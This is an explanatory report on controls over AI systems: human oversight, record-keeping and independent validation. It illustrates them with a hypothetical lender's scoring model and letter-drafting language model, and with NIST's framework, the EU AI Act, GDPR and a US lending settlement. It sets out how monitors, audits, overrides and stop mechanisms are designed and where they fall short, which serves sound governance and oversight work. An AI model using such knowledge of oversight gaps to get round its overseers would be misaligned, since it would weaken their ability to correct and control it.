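# Human oversight, auditability and independent validation as controls on AI systems

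## The three controls and what each is meant to catch

Governments, standards bodies and bank supervisors repeatedly cite three ways for organisations to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems under control. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person understand, check, overrule or stop the system. Auditability means keeping enough trustworthy records for someone to work out afterwards what happened. In independent validation, people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval test whether it is fit for its intended use. All three fit the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) definition of a control, which is any action by management, the board or others to manage risk and make an organisation more likely to meet its objectives.

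The three controls catch different errors. Suppose, for example, that a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A scoring model, a statistical program trained on past loans, estimates how likely each applicant is to repay and recommends approval or refusal. A language model then drafts letters telling refused applicants the reasons. The lender built the scoring model and rents the language model from a technology company.

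The developer is the organisation that builds and supplies an AI system (EU law says "provider"), and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Our lender is both developer and deployer of the scoring model, but only the deployer of the language model. The distinction matters because the two parties know different things. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) points out that a developer often has no information about how others will use its system, while a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer did not see. For example, the technology company may have tested its language model thoroughly, but not on loan refusals.

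### A wrong refusal, a complaint and a pattern

Human oversight is meant to catch errors when a person has information that the model lacks and there is still time to act. For example, if a clerk enters an applicant's monthly salary as an annual one, the score comes out far too low and the model recommends refusal. A loan officer who compares the figure with the payslip can overrule the recommendation before any letter goes out. The lender can put the officer in the loop, so that no recommendation takes effect until a person approves it, or on the loop, so that decisions go out automatically while a person watches and can intervene. The second arrangement is tempting at roughly 480 applications per working day. Under either arrangement, officers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

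The power to overrule a model can also do harm, as one case suggests. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, reports a settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that uses AI models to decide on applications. Earnest denies the allegations and admitted nothing. According to the settlement document, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's written policies required a senior credit officer or committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation, but until 2018 underwriters overrode it at their own discretion, on price as well as approval. An underwriter could, for instance, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them, and some applicants with similar finances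 got different outcomes. If the allegations are right, Earnest's staff could overrule the model, but this was not a working control because nobody could tell afterwards whether an override had corrected an error or introduced one.

Suppose an applicant whom our lender refused last year complains. To explain the refusal, the lender needs the data it held on the applicant that day, the version of the scoring model it used, the score, the cut-off for approval, any change an officer made, and the letter itself. If the lender has retrained the model since, running the old application through today's version will not explain the original decision. Records let the lender find out whether the refusal was wrong and let an outsider check the lender's account of it, although they cannot undo the refusal.

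US credit law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest's staff had to pick theirs from a drop-down menu that at various times left out factors the models used, such as the applicant's school. When the true reason was missing, they chose another. Earnest also deployed a model to generate reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific one, and an employee then had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application without any insight into that model. A language model could make a false reason harder to notice, because it will readily produce a plausible one that had nothing to do with the score. The lender can detect this only if its records link each stated reason to the inputs that lowered the score. The settlement requires Earnest to document every algorithmic underwriting decision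 and keep the documentation for four years. Earnest must also keep a record of each application's inputs, the model's prediction and how staff used it, and an inventory showing when each model was in use.

Some errors are invisible in any single file. Say that 500 of the 10,000 monthly applicants have recently become self-employed, and that the scoring model wrongly refuses 12 per cent of them, against 2 per cent of everyone else. That makes 60 wrong refusals in the small group and 190 in the large one, 250 in all, so the overall rate of 2.5 per cent looks respectable. A loan officer who reads 40 files a day, and spots every error in them, will meet about one wrongly refused self-employed applicant a week and about four others. From the officer's chair, the self-employed are not even the main problem. A validator who draws 500 files from each group and works out the right decision for each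 would expect to find 60 wrong refusals in one pile and 10 in the other. (Repayment data alone would not reveal this, because people who are refused a loan never get the chance to repay it.)

According to the Attorney General, Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, meaning harm that falls more heavily on one group even though the rule does not mention that group. Until September 2017, one of its models used the average default rate at the applicant's college, and the state alleges that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised. An underwriter reviewing a single application would have seen a number for the college, but not the difference between groups.

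Validation tests, with evidence, whether a system is fit for its intended use, whereas verification checks whether it was built to its specification. Our scoring model could pass verification and still work poorly for self-employed applicants. NIST takes its definition of validation from an international quality standard, ISO 9000, which ties it to "a specific intended use or application", so validating a model for car loans does not validate it for mortgages. For the language model, even verification is limited. In an outline for a standard on AI testing, NIST notes that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for large models, and that test results will often reveal tendencies or likelihoods. The lender may learn that two in every hundred sampled letters gave a wrong reason, but it cannot tell from this whether the next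 letter will be correct.

### Internal and external checks

An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Audit*, adds that auditors must not be responsible for the thing they examine. An audit is supposed to produce assurance, which is "justified confidence" (a phrase in the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Glossary of Terms*, 2024) in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead treats assurance as broader and more constructive than an audit, running through a system's whole life and covering how people built it as well as what it does.

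Checks on an AI system also differ in who carries them out and who gets to read the result.

| Kind of check | Who does the work | Who receives the report | At the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control | Managers, staff and specialist risk teams | Management | Officers review refusals; a validation team tests the scoring model |
| Internal audit | The organisation's own auditors, who take no management decisions | The board and management | Auditors check whether officers really review refusals and whether the validation team's work is rigorous |
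| External audit | A customer, certification body, public authority or outside firm | The party that commissioned or required the audit, and often the organisation's board | A certification body examines the lender's procedures for AI |

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) divides external audits into second-party audits, in which a customer audits its supplier, and third-party audits, which include certification and statutory audits. Internal audits are first-party. If our lender sent its own people to examine the technology company's testing, that would be a second-party audit. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include the lender's own validation team, so a developer who says a third party tested its product should be asked whether the tester was outside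 the company or only outside the team responsible for the system.

An in-house validation team is independent of the model's builders but not of the company. The usual framework for these roles is the IIA's Three Lines Model, which the institute revised in July 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the first line runs the business and owns its risks, the second consists of specialists who monitor and challenge the first, and the third is internal audit, which reports to the board. A validation team normally belongs to the second line. In the earlier version of the model, the IIA wrote that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit remains more independent only if it stays out of second-line work. If the lender's chief auditor also ran the validation team, the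 auditor would be judging their own work, and the IIA's *Statements of Position* call for safeguards when a chief auditor takes on second-line duties.

Outside auditors may not get the data they need, as Kim and colleagues observe, whereas insiders have the access but also a conflict of interest. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outside stakeholders and the public do not see internal audits as credible and independent. The need for expertise makes the conflict harder to avoid, because the people who understand an AI system best are often the ones who worked on it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns against letting staff audit controls they recently helped design, unless a cooling-off period comes first. Confidentiality also limits what outsiders learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that boards, executives and in some cases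 regulators see the full report, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

External audits are less common in published work on AI than the word "audit" suggests. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that over 66 per cent were concepts or proposals.

It may be better to treat independence as a matter of degree. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade it from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, whether the auditor's tools share components with the system under audit, and who could have altered the evidence. The whole audit gets the lowest of the three grades. They devised the scheme for AI agents, which act with little supervision, and think a conventional audit is enough for a model that scores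 applications for a human to decide. But the same questions apply to our lender's letters. Suppose the lender pays an outside firm to check them (grade 2 for control), the firm checks them with the same language model that wrote them (grade 0 for shared components), and the evidence is a log that the technology company controls (grade 1). The audit scores 0. The outside firm's name on the report would hide the fact that the model, when checking the letters, would probably miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

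### How the controls depend on one another

The validator could sort the files into two piles only because the lender had kept both refusals and approvals and had recorded each applicant's type of employment. If the lender had deleted refused applications after 90 days, the validator could not have found the pattern. Ghanem and Al-Bander distinguish a record's integrity from its coverage, because an authentic log can still hold only part of what happened. For example, a validator could not identify wrong refusals from an authentic archive of only approved loans. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of what it covers and what it leaves out.

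The validator's findings have to reach the loan officers. An officer who knows that the model does badly with the newly self-employed can spend more time on those files and less on the rest, instead of giving every file the same attention. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the US central bank issued with two other bank regulators, states more generally that using a model effectively depends on clearly understanding its limitations.

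Officers should also record their overrides, with reasons, and share them with the validator. A cluster of corrections among the self-employed, for example, would show the validator where to start looking. Without such records, bad human decisions can pass into the next model unnoticed. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest designed a later scoring model, in part or in whole, to replicate its earlier lending decisions, which the state calls arbitrary and unfair.

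### Frameworks, standards, guidance and law

The documents that call for these controls differ in force. An organisation may adopt as much or as little of a voluntary framework, such as NIST's, as it likes. A certifiable standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's management system for AI (its linked policies, roles, procedures and reviews), is also optional. But a lender that wants the certificate has to satisfy an outside auditor, and a business partner can require the certificate in a contract. In supervisory guidance, a regulator sets out what it considers sound practice. The Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from their 2026 guidance, although they may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The guidance excludes generative AI, so at a large bank it would cover the scoring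 model but not the language model that drafts the letters. Binding law, such as the duty to give a refused applicant specific reasons, applies regardless of what the lender has signed up to, and courts and public authorities can enforce it. Documents that are not binding by themselves can still affect what a lender must do. Earnest's settlement, for example, requires the company to run a governance programme that reflects, at a minimum, applicable guidance and best practices for AI.

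## What the NIST framework asks of developers and deployers

NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, builds, buys or uses AI. The central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. In Map, the organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. In Measure, it tests and monitors the system. In Manage, it decides what to do about the risks, including whether to use the system at all.

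The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, and each subcategory describes an outcome rather than a step. For example, MAP 3.5 begins "Processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", but the lender decides how many loan officers should review how many files. NIST states that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of the subcategories. It expects most users to set up Govern first and then start on Map. A companion Playbook, also voluntary, suggests actions for each subcategory.

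NIST asks the organisation to document something in just over half of the framework's 72 subcategories, so a lender that followed them all would have extensive documentation on each system. Most of it would describe the purpose, risks and test results of the system as a whole. No subcategory mentions a record of each individual decision. Unless the lender had chosen to keep such records, it could have complete documentation on its scoring model and still be unable to explain last year's refusal to an applicant who complained.

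### Evidence from the developer and the deployer

NIST does not divide the subcategories between developers and deployers or list the documents that would prove an outcome. The table gives examples for the language model that drafts refusal letters. For its own scoring model, the lender would need the evidence in both columns.

| Subcategory | Technology company (developer) | Lender (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
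| GOVERN 3.2: roles in oversight | A statement of the checks it expects customers' staff to make | A policy naming who reviews letters, who may change them and who may stop the system |
| MAP 2.2: limits of the system | A description of known failures, such as plausible but false reasons | Instructions telling officers what those failures look like in a refusal letter |
| MAP 3.4: operator proficiency | Training material on the model's output | Results showing that officers can spot a wrong reason |
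| MAP 3.5: oversight processes | Features that let a customer hold letters for approval | The written review procedure and the results of a trial |
| MEASURE 1.3: assessors | Names and reporting lines of testers who did not build the model | The same for whoever tested the letters at the lender |
| MEASURE 2: documented testing | Test sets, metrics, tools and results for each version | Results on the lender's own refusals, broken down by type of applicant |
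| MANAGE 2.4: switching off | Warnings about faults and a way back to an earlier version | The trigger for stopping, the person who decides and the record of a rehearsal |
| MANAGE 4.1: monitoring, appeal and override | A channel for reporting errors and a log of changes to the model | Monitoring results, complaints, appeals and officers' corrections |

GOVERN 3.2 concerns roles in overseeing AI systems and in "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for the ways people and AI systems share a task. In the Playbook, NIST recommends distinguishing the people who oversee a system from those who use it. At the lender, an officer who reads the score and decides on an application is a user, so someone else should monitor how often officers overrule the model, and why. The allegations against Earnest suggest that a written policy proves little by itself, so an assessor should also ask for a sample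 of real overrides.

Under MAP 2.2, the organisation documents a system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions. The technology company is better placed to know how often its model invents a reason in the letters, while the lender knows what credit law requires them to contain. They have to exchange this information before either can write a useful warning for loan officers.

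MAP 3.4 and 3.5 require the organisation to define, assess and document how operators become proficient and how oversight works. Assessing is the hard part, since a training certificate and a flow chart would be enough to define and document both. The lender could slip 50 letters with reasons it knows are wrong into the officers' normal queue, make sure none are posted, and count how many the officers catch. If they caught 20, the lender's process would be defined and documented but would have missed 60 per cent of the errors. NIST does not state whether that miss rate is acceptable.

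### Testing, and who does it

MEASURE 1.3 is the closest the Core comes to independent validation. It recommends that regular assessments involve "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers", independent assessors, or both. A data scientist from another team at the same company would therefore be enough. In the first draft, from 2022, which the software trade association BSA quoted in its comments to NIST, an independent third party or experts who were not front-line developers would "ideally" conduct the evaluation. NIST dropped "ideally" from the final text but asked only that such people be "involved". A developer could satisfy this wording by inviting one outsider to comment on tests that its own engineers had designed and run.

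NIST's Playbook goes further. Under Govern, it suggests that separate managers run development and testing, and it describes structures in which testers report through risk management or directly to executives. Under *Measure*, the chapter on testing, it suggests checking whether testers have enough "independence and stature", and enough resources, to do the job. NIST also recommends looking beyond averages across test cases to find clusters of serious failures, such as the scoring model's wrong refusals of the newly self-employed.

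MEASURE 2 covers the tests themselves and has 13 subcategories. Among other things, the organisation documents its test sets, metrics and tools (2.1), demonstrates performance in conditions similar to actual use (2.3), records the limits on how far its results generalise (2.5), evaluates fairness and bias (2.11), and checks whether its testing methods are effective (2.13). The technology company cannot do all of this for the lender, because its general tests did not cover loan refusals. The lender can test refusals but cannot see inside the model. For systems bought from a supplier, NIST's *Manage*, another Playbook chapter, suggests using testing processes that provide transparency without exposing the supplier's proprietary algorithms. The lender could give the language model old applications that were refused for reasons the lender already knows, and compare the model's letters with those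 reasons.

### Stopping a system and hearing appeals

MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results do not fit its intended use. Superseding the language model means bypassing it, for instance by having officers write letters from a template. NIST recommends in the Playbook that organisations set thresholds for such a step in advance and plan for a backup.

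A higher threshold for stopping the model means fewer false alarms but a slower reaction to real problems. Suppose the lender checks 200 randomly chosen letters a week, 2 per cent of letters normally give a wrong reason, and the lender stops the model whenever it finds eight or more wrong letters in the sample. At the normal error rate, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about one week in 20. If the error rate rises to 5 per cent, the sample will reach the threshold in about four weeks out of five, so the lender will usually react within a week or two.

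NIST suggests that after a shutdown, organisations preserve materials for forensic, regulatory and legal review, look for the root cause, and set criteria for bringing the system back. Its advice on retiring a system, under GOVERN 1.7, also supports later review. An organisation should decide how long to store old models and anything else needed to understand or run them. Without these, the lender could not rerun an application through the model it used last year.

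MANAGE 4.1 covers monitoring after launch, including "appeal and override". The lender needs to record both appeals by applicants and overrides by loan officers. Appeals alone are a weak signal. If one in 25 wrongly refused applicants appeals, the lender's 250 wrong refusals a month lead to ten appeals, of which two or three come from the newly self-employed, too few for anyone to spot a pattern. Repeating the tests after deployment, which NIST also suggests, would reveal the pattern much sooner.

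### The Generative AI Profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology, sector or use. The Generative AI Profile, which NIST released on 26 July 2024, would cover the lender's language model but not its scoring model. In it, NIST describes risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions under each of the four functions. Like the Playbook, the profile has no pass mark. One of the 12 risks is confabulation, the confident presentation of false content, such as an invented reason for refusing a loan. Another concerns how people work with these systems and includes automation bias. NIST also advises that the people who run structured exercises to collect human feedback on a model should not be directly involved in developing it.

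### No thresholds, no definition of independence, no certificate

The lender could meet every subcategory in the table and still run a poor system, because NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance and performance limits. A lender that accepts up to 3 per cent wrong refusals overall would pass the scoring model, while a stricter lender that accepts no more than 5 per cent in any group would fail it because the rate among the newly self-employed is too high. Both could truthfully report that they had set a limit, tested against it and documented the result. MEASURE 1.1 also allows an organisation to leave a risk unmeasured, provided it documents the omission.

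The Core does not define an independent assessor either. CDT (2025), from the US advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, grades assessors' independence as low, medium or high. It sees some value even in the lowest grade, because insiders' access can make a self-assessment thorough, and others can later scrutinise the documents it leaves. A customer can learn from such a grade how independent the assessor was, but not from a bare claim to have met MEASURE 1.3, because the assessor could be a close colleague of the developers or an outside laboratory.

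NIST does not certify organisations against the framework, and a company that says it follows the NIST AI RMF may be following five subcategories or all 72. A company that wants a certificate needs a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor could still use NIST's material. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* sets out what an AI audit should cover, including whether the system is fit for purpose where people use it and whether its controls work as claimed. Most items on its list match actions in the Playbook. But the auditor would have to take the pass mark from the lender, a law or a contract, and should tell readers which.

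NIST would reply that the framework has to suit everyone. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", for organisations of all sizes. A 2 per cent error rate might be tolerable in letters that a person checks before posting and disastrous in a system that controls a power station, so a single limit would be wrong for most users. In the Playbook, NIST points organisations to existing rules on risk tolerance in their own sector, and admits that separate teams for development, risk management and audit may be impractical for small organisations. These are good reasons not to set universal thresholds, but weaker reasons to leave independence undefined, because organisations in any sector can sensibly ask who pays the assessor and who can change the report.

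### Legal weight in Texas and Colorado

State legislators have given NIST's voluntary text some legal force. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, including intentional unlawful discrimination. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's latest Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Our lender could therefore use evidence of the kind in the table as part of a legal defence. It is hard to predict how much of that evidence would amount to substantial compliance, because NIST does not issue scores or certificates.

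Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and made NIST's framework one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. The bill also offered a defence to companies that complied with a recognised framework and found and cured their own violations. In 2025 legislators postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A lender would need to check the statute now in force before relying on the 2024 text or summaries of it.

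### The revision of version 1.0

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 called on NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Slides from NIST (2026), dated 27 March, list the revised framework as upcoming work. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, confirms that the revision is under way but gives no release date and links to no draft. The Playbook will follow once the framework is finished.

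NIST's own page shows a concept note for a new profile, released on 7 April 2026, but no draft of version 2.0. CallSphere's *NIST AI RMF 2.0 update*, a post on a vendor's blog, reports that NIST published such a draft the next day. Under the numbering rule in version 1.0, NIST will call a minor revision 1.1 and change the first number only for a major one. NIST expects to hold a formal review, with input from the AI community, no later than 2028.

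The deletions could accidentally affect human oversight. GOVERN 3.2, on roles in oversight, belongs to a category whose text begins "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes", which NIST will presumably have to rewrite or remove. GOVERN 3.2 mentions none of the topics on the White House's list, so NIST could keep it, perhaps under another number. MAP 1.2, which recommends demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, seems more likely to be changed or removed. Until the new text appears, a lender that cites subcategories in its contracts should specify version 1.0.

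*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated 7 April 2026, is a two-page plan for a profile on critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on for things like power and transport. The profile is meant to help operators of these systems tell developers, in terms developers can act on, what they need from a trustworthy AI system. *Concept Note* emphasises needs that matter less in an office, including predictable behaviour and the ability to fail safely. Its examples include diagnostic assistants that use an AI bill of materials (a list of a system's components) to give traceable, auditable reasons for their recommendations, and systems that alert human supervisors as performance degrades. A third example is plant monitoring that watches for conditions outside the range in which someone has verified the system. These examples are more concrete than most of the Core, but the note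 sets no numerical limits. The US government counts financial services as critical infrastructure, so the finished profile may be relevant to lenders too.

Readers looking for these documents will also find a new term for AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST is now changing its communications to use "super intelligence", or SI, although the agency's topic page still showed the framework's old title the day after the order was signed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, uses the new term and covers attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. It lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users when something goes wrong as a task for future work. For now, the lender and the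 technology company would have to settle in their contract who must warn whom if the language model starts inventing reasons.

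## What the law requires a human overseer to be able to do

NIST lets each organisation decide what its overseers should be able to do. The European Union's AI Act lists what they must be able to do, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or identify people remotely by their faces. If our lender also does business in the EU, its scoring model will be a high-risk system, and the lender will have the duties of both developer and deployer. The language model probably isn't high-risk, since it only words a refusal after the decision. The oversight duties for systems like the scoring model start on 2 December 2027.

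### The five abilities in Article 14

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law with the July 2026 changes, a developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer must also provide the system to the deployer in a form that lets its overseers do five things.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. At the lender, officers would need to know about the scoring model's weakness with newly self-employed applicants. The developer can explain this weakness to them only if somebody has tested the model on that group.

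The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that, like the scoring model, give people information or recommendations for their decisions. This requirement covers only awareness, so a warning on the officer's screen might satisfy it, even though an officer who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong score.

The overseer must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. If an applicant scores 540 and the cut-off is 560, the officer needs to know whether 20 points is a large gap and which inputs lowered the score. In the earlier case of the wrongly entered salary, a tool that ranks inputs by their effect would probably put income first and so lead the officer to check the payslip.

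An overseer must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. If the lender sends refusal letters automatically, officers need a way to reverse a refusal after the letter has gone out. This requirement has no rule on when to use these powers, so a lender could comply with it and still have the unexplained overrides that Massachusetts alleges at Earnest.

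The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. For a machine, this often means standing still. Halting the scoring model safely might mean queuing applications for officers to decide by hand, since refusing everyone by default would not be safe for the applicants.

All five abilities are qualified by the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", and oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The wording seems to let a deployer divide the abilities among several people. For example, loan officers could override individual refusals while a manager could stop the model. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output.

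A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false match in a hundred gets past both. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will do worse, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

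The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A shopping centre therefore needs two people to confirm a match before it turns someone away, but a police force may need only one to check a match that could lead to an arrest.

### Who builds the means of oversight and who supplies the people

Under Article 14, developers can build oversight measures into the system, when this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the lender's data scientists could build an override field that requires a reason, and write instructions for officers to compare the income in the file with the payslip.

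The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. At the lender, competence might mean being able to assess a borrower without the score, and training might cover this model's weaknesses. An officer who needs a sales manager's permission to change a refusal lacks authority. Support presumably includes time. If three officers share the lender's 480 applications per working day, each has about three minutes per file.

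Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources when it carries out the developer's oversight measures. A developer can therefore prescribe a payslip check but cannot dictate how many officers do it. In our example, the same company makes both decisions. But when a lender buys its scoring model from another company, the developer may have written the instructions for a team of twelve when the lender has only three officers.

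Deployers have less freedom once they find a serious problem. If the lender has reason to think that the model endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay and suspend the model. A finding that wrong refusals fall mainly on one ethnic group could well trigger this duty. Under NIST's framework, by contrast, the lender sets its own threshold for suspending the model.

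Financial institutions subject to governance rules under EU financial services law can fulfil the AI Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system by following those rules. Following them does not fulfil the duty to assign overseers, so a bank with excellent model monitoring would still need to show who can overrule the model. It would also have to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

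Dividing the duties works only if each company passes on the information the next one needs about the system. If the lender replaced its scoring model with one built on the rented language model, it would become the developer of a high-risk system whose main component it could not inspect. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), working with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, examined this problem for hiring in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They argue that the Act offers little operational guidance, and that a company that builds on someone else's model may struggle to get the technical information needed to show compliance. The deployer then has trouble overseeing the system, however good its staff.

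### "Solely automated" decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, as a loan refusal does. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

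Article 22 therefore depends on whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 depends on what an overseer is able to do. Baum and Laux (2026) observe in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop. On that reading, Article 22 does not apply to the lender if an officer genuinely decides each application. If refusals go out automatically while an officer watches, the lender needs one of the exceptions.

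The Court of Justice of the European Union made the rules on automated decisions harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. It could argue that it made no decision, since the lender approved or refused the loan. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

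The judgment matters to anyone who adds a human at the end of an automated process. If our lender bought its scores from an agency, and its officers refused almost everyone below the cut-off, the agency could fall under Article 22 even though a person signed every refusal. The judgment applies less directly to the lender's own model, because one company both scores and decides. Still, if officers almost never departed from the score, their record would be poor evidence that people make the decisions.

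### Gates and switches

Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 uses the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop". Baum and Laux distinguish the two by the person's causal role. A person in the loop acts as a gate that every decision must pass, while a person on the loop acts as a switch that can stop or change decisions on their way through. How closely the person examines the decisions doesn't affect the definition. An officer who signs every refusal unread is in the loop, while one who studies every refusal during a 24-hour veto period is on the loop, because the letters will go out if the officer does nothing.

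Baum and Laux argue that a well-run switch may protect people better than the gate that the wording of Article 22 seems to require. A gate guarantees that a person acts, but that person may merely click "approve", which would not make them a human overseer under Baum and Laux's definition. The definition requires someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. The person at the gate is also part of the process they are supposed to check, which creates conflicts of interest and encourages automation bias.

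At the lender, for example, a gate with three officers allows about three minutes for every file, including thousands that the model has handled correctly. If the lender used a switch instead, one officer could spend 12 minutes on each of the day's roughly 24 applications from newly self-employed people and still have time for 16 others. Those 24 files contain about three wrong refusals, nearly a quarter of the lender's daily total.

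However, this compares a good switch with a bad gate. European data protection authorities have long taken the view that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, so the law already requires a person at a gate to do more than click to approve. Baum and Laux accept that moving a person from gate to switch can make the job harder, because the person must stay vigilant without the engagement that comes from taking part. A switch's failure is also harder to notice. If the officer is off sick, a gate stops the letters and the lender soon notices, but with a switch every letter still goes out.

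Timing also limits what a switch can do. An officer can spare an applicant a refusal only by intervening before it takes effect. Baum and Laux count a weekly review of past decisions as a form of being on the loop. Such a review can improve the model for next month's applicants, but it comes too late for last week's applicants unless the lender reopens their files.

An EU lender may need both officers who decide individual cases, to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and someone else who watches for patterns across cases and can stop the model, to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act. Baum and Laux recommend layering oversight this way when the person deciding individual cases is also the only plausible overseer.

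### When AI-written text counts as reviewed

Article 50 of the AI Act separately requires deployers to disclose when AI generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

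The European Commission (2026), in its guidelines of 20 July, describes human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. Correcting spelling, having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving quick approval without engaging with the content is not enough. An article needs a label if a second AI system edits it and a person then skims it for grammar.

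Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission adds that readers should be able to easily find out who holds it and how to contact them.

This rule does not cover the lender's refusal letters, because private correspondence does not count as published text, but it may cover the lender's website. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, gives the example of a financial company that publishes AI-generated market commentary without substantive human review. If an economist at our lender checked such a commentary against the underlying figures, and the lender took editorial responsibility, the lender could publish it without a label. If the marketing department then used the language model to rewrite the conclusion, the exemption would no longer apply, because the Commission treats any substantive AI change after sign-off as new AI-generated text.

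This definition of review legally applies only to published text, but it is more concrete than anything in Article 14. The lender could use it for the refusal letters, which would require an officer to compare each stated reason with the inputs that lowered the score, instead of checking that the letter reads well.

### US federal agencies and California

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets rules for the US government's own use of AI. This Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum, known as M-25-21, binds federal agencies, not private lenders. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on rights or safety (Akin Gump, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*). ML Strategies lists access to credit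 among the subjects of these decisions. An agency that used our scoring model for government loans would therefore be covered even if an officer signed every decision.

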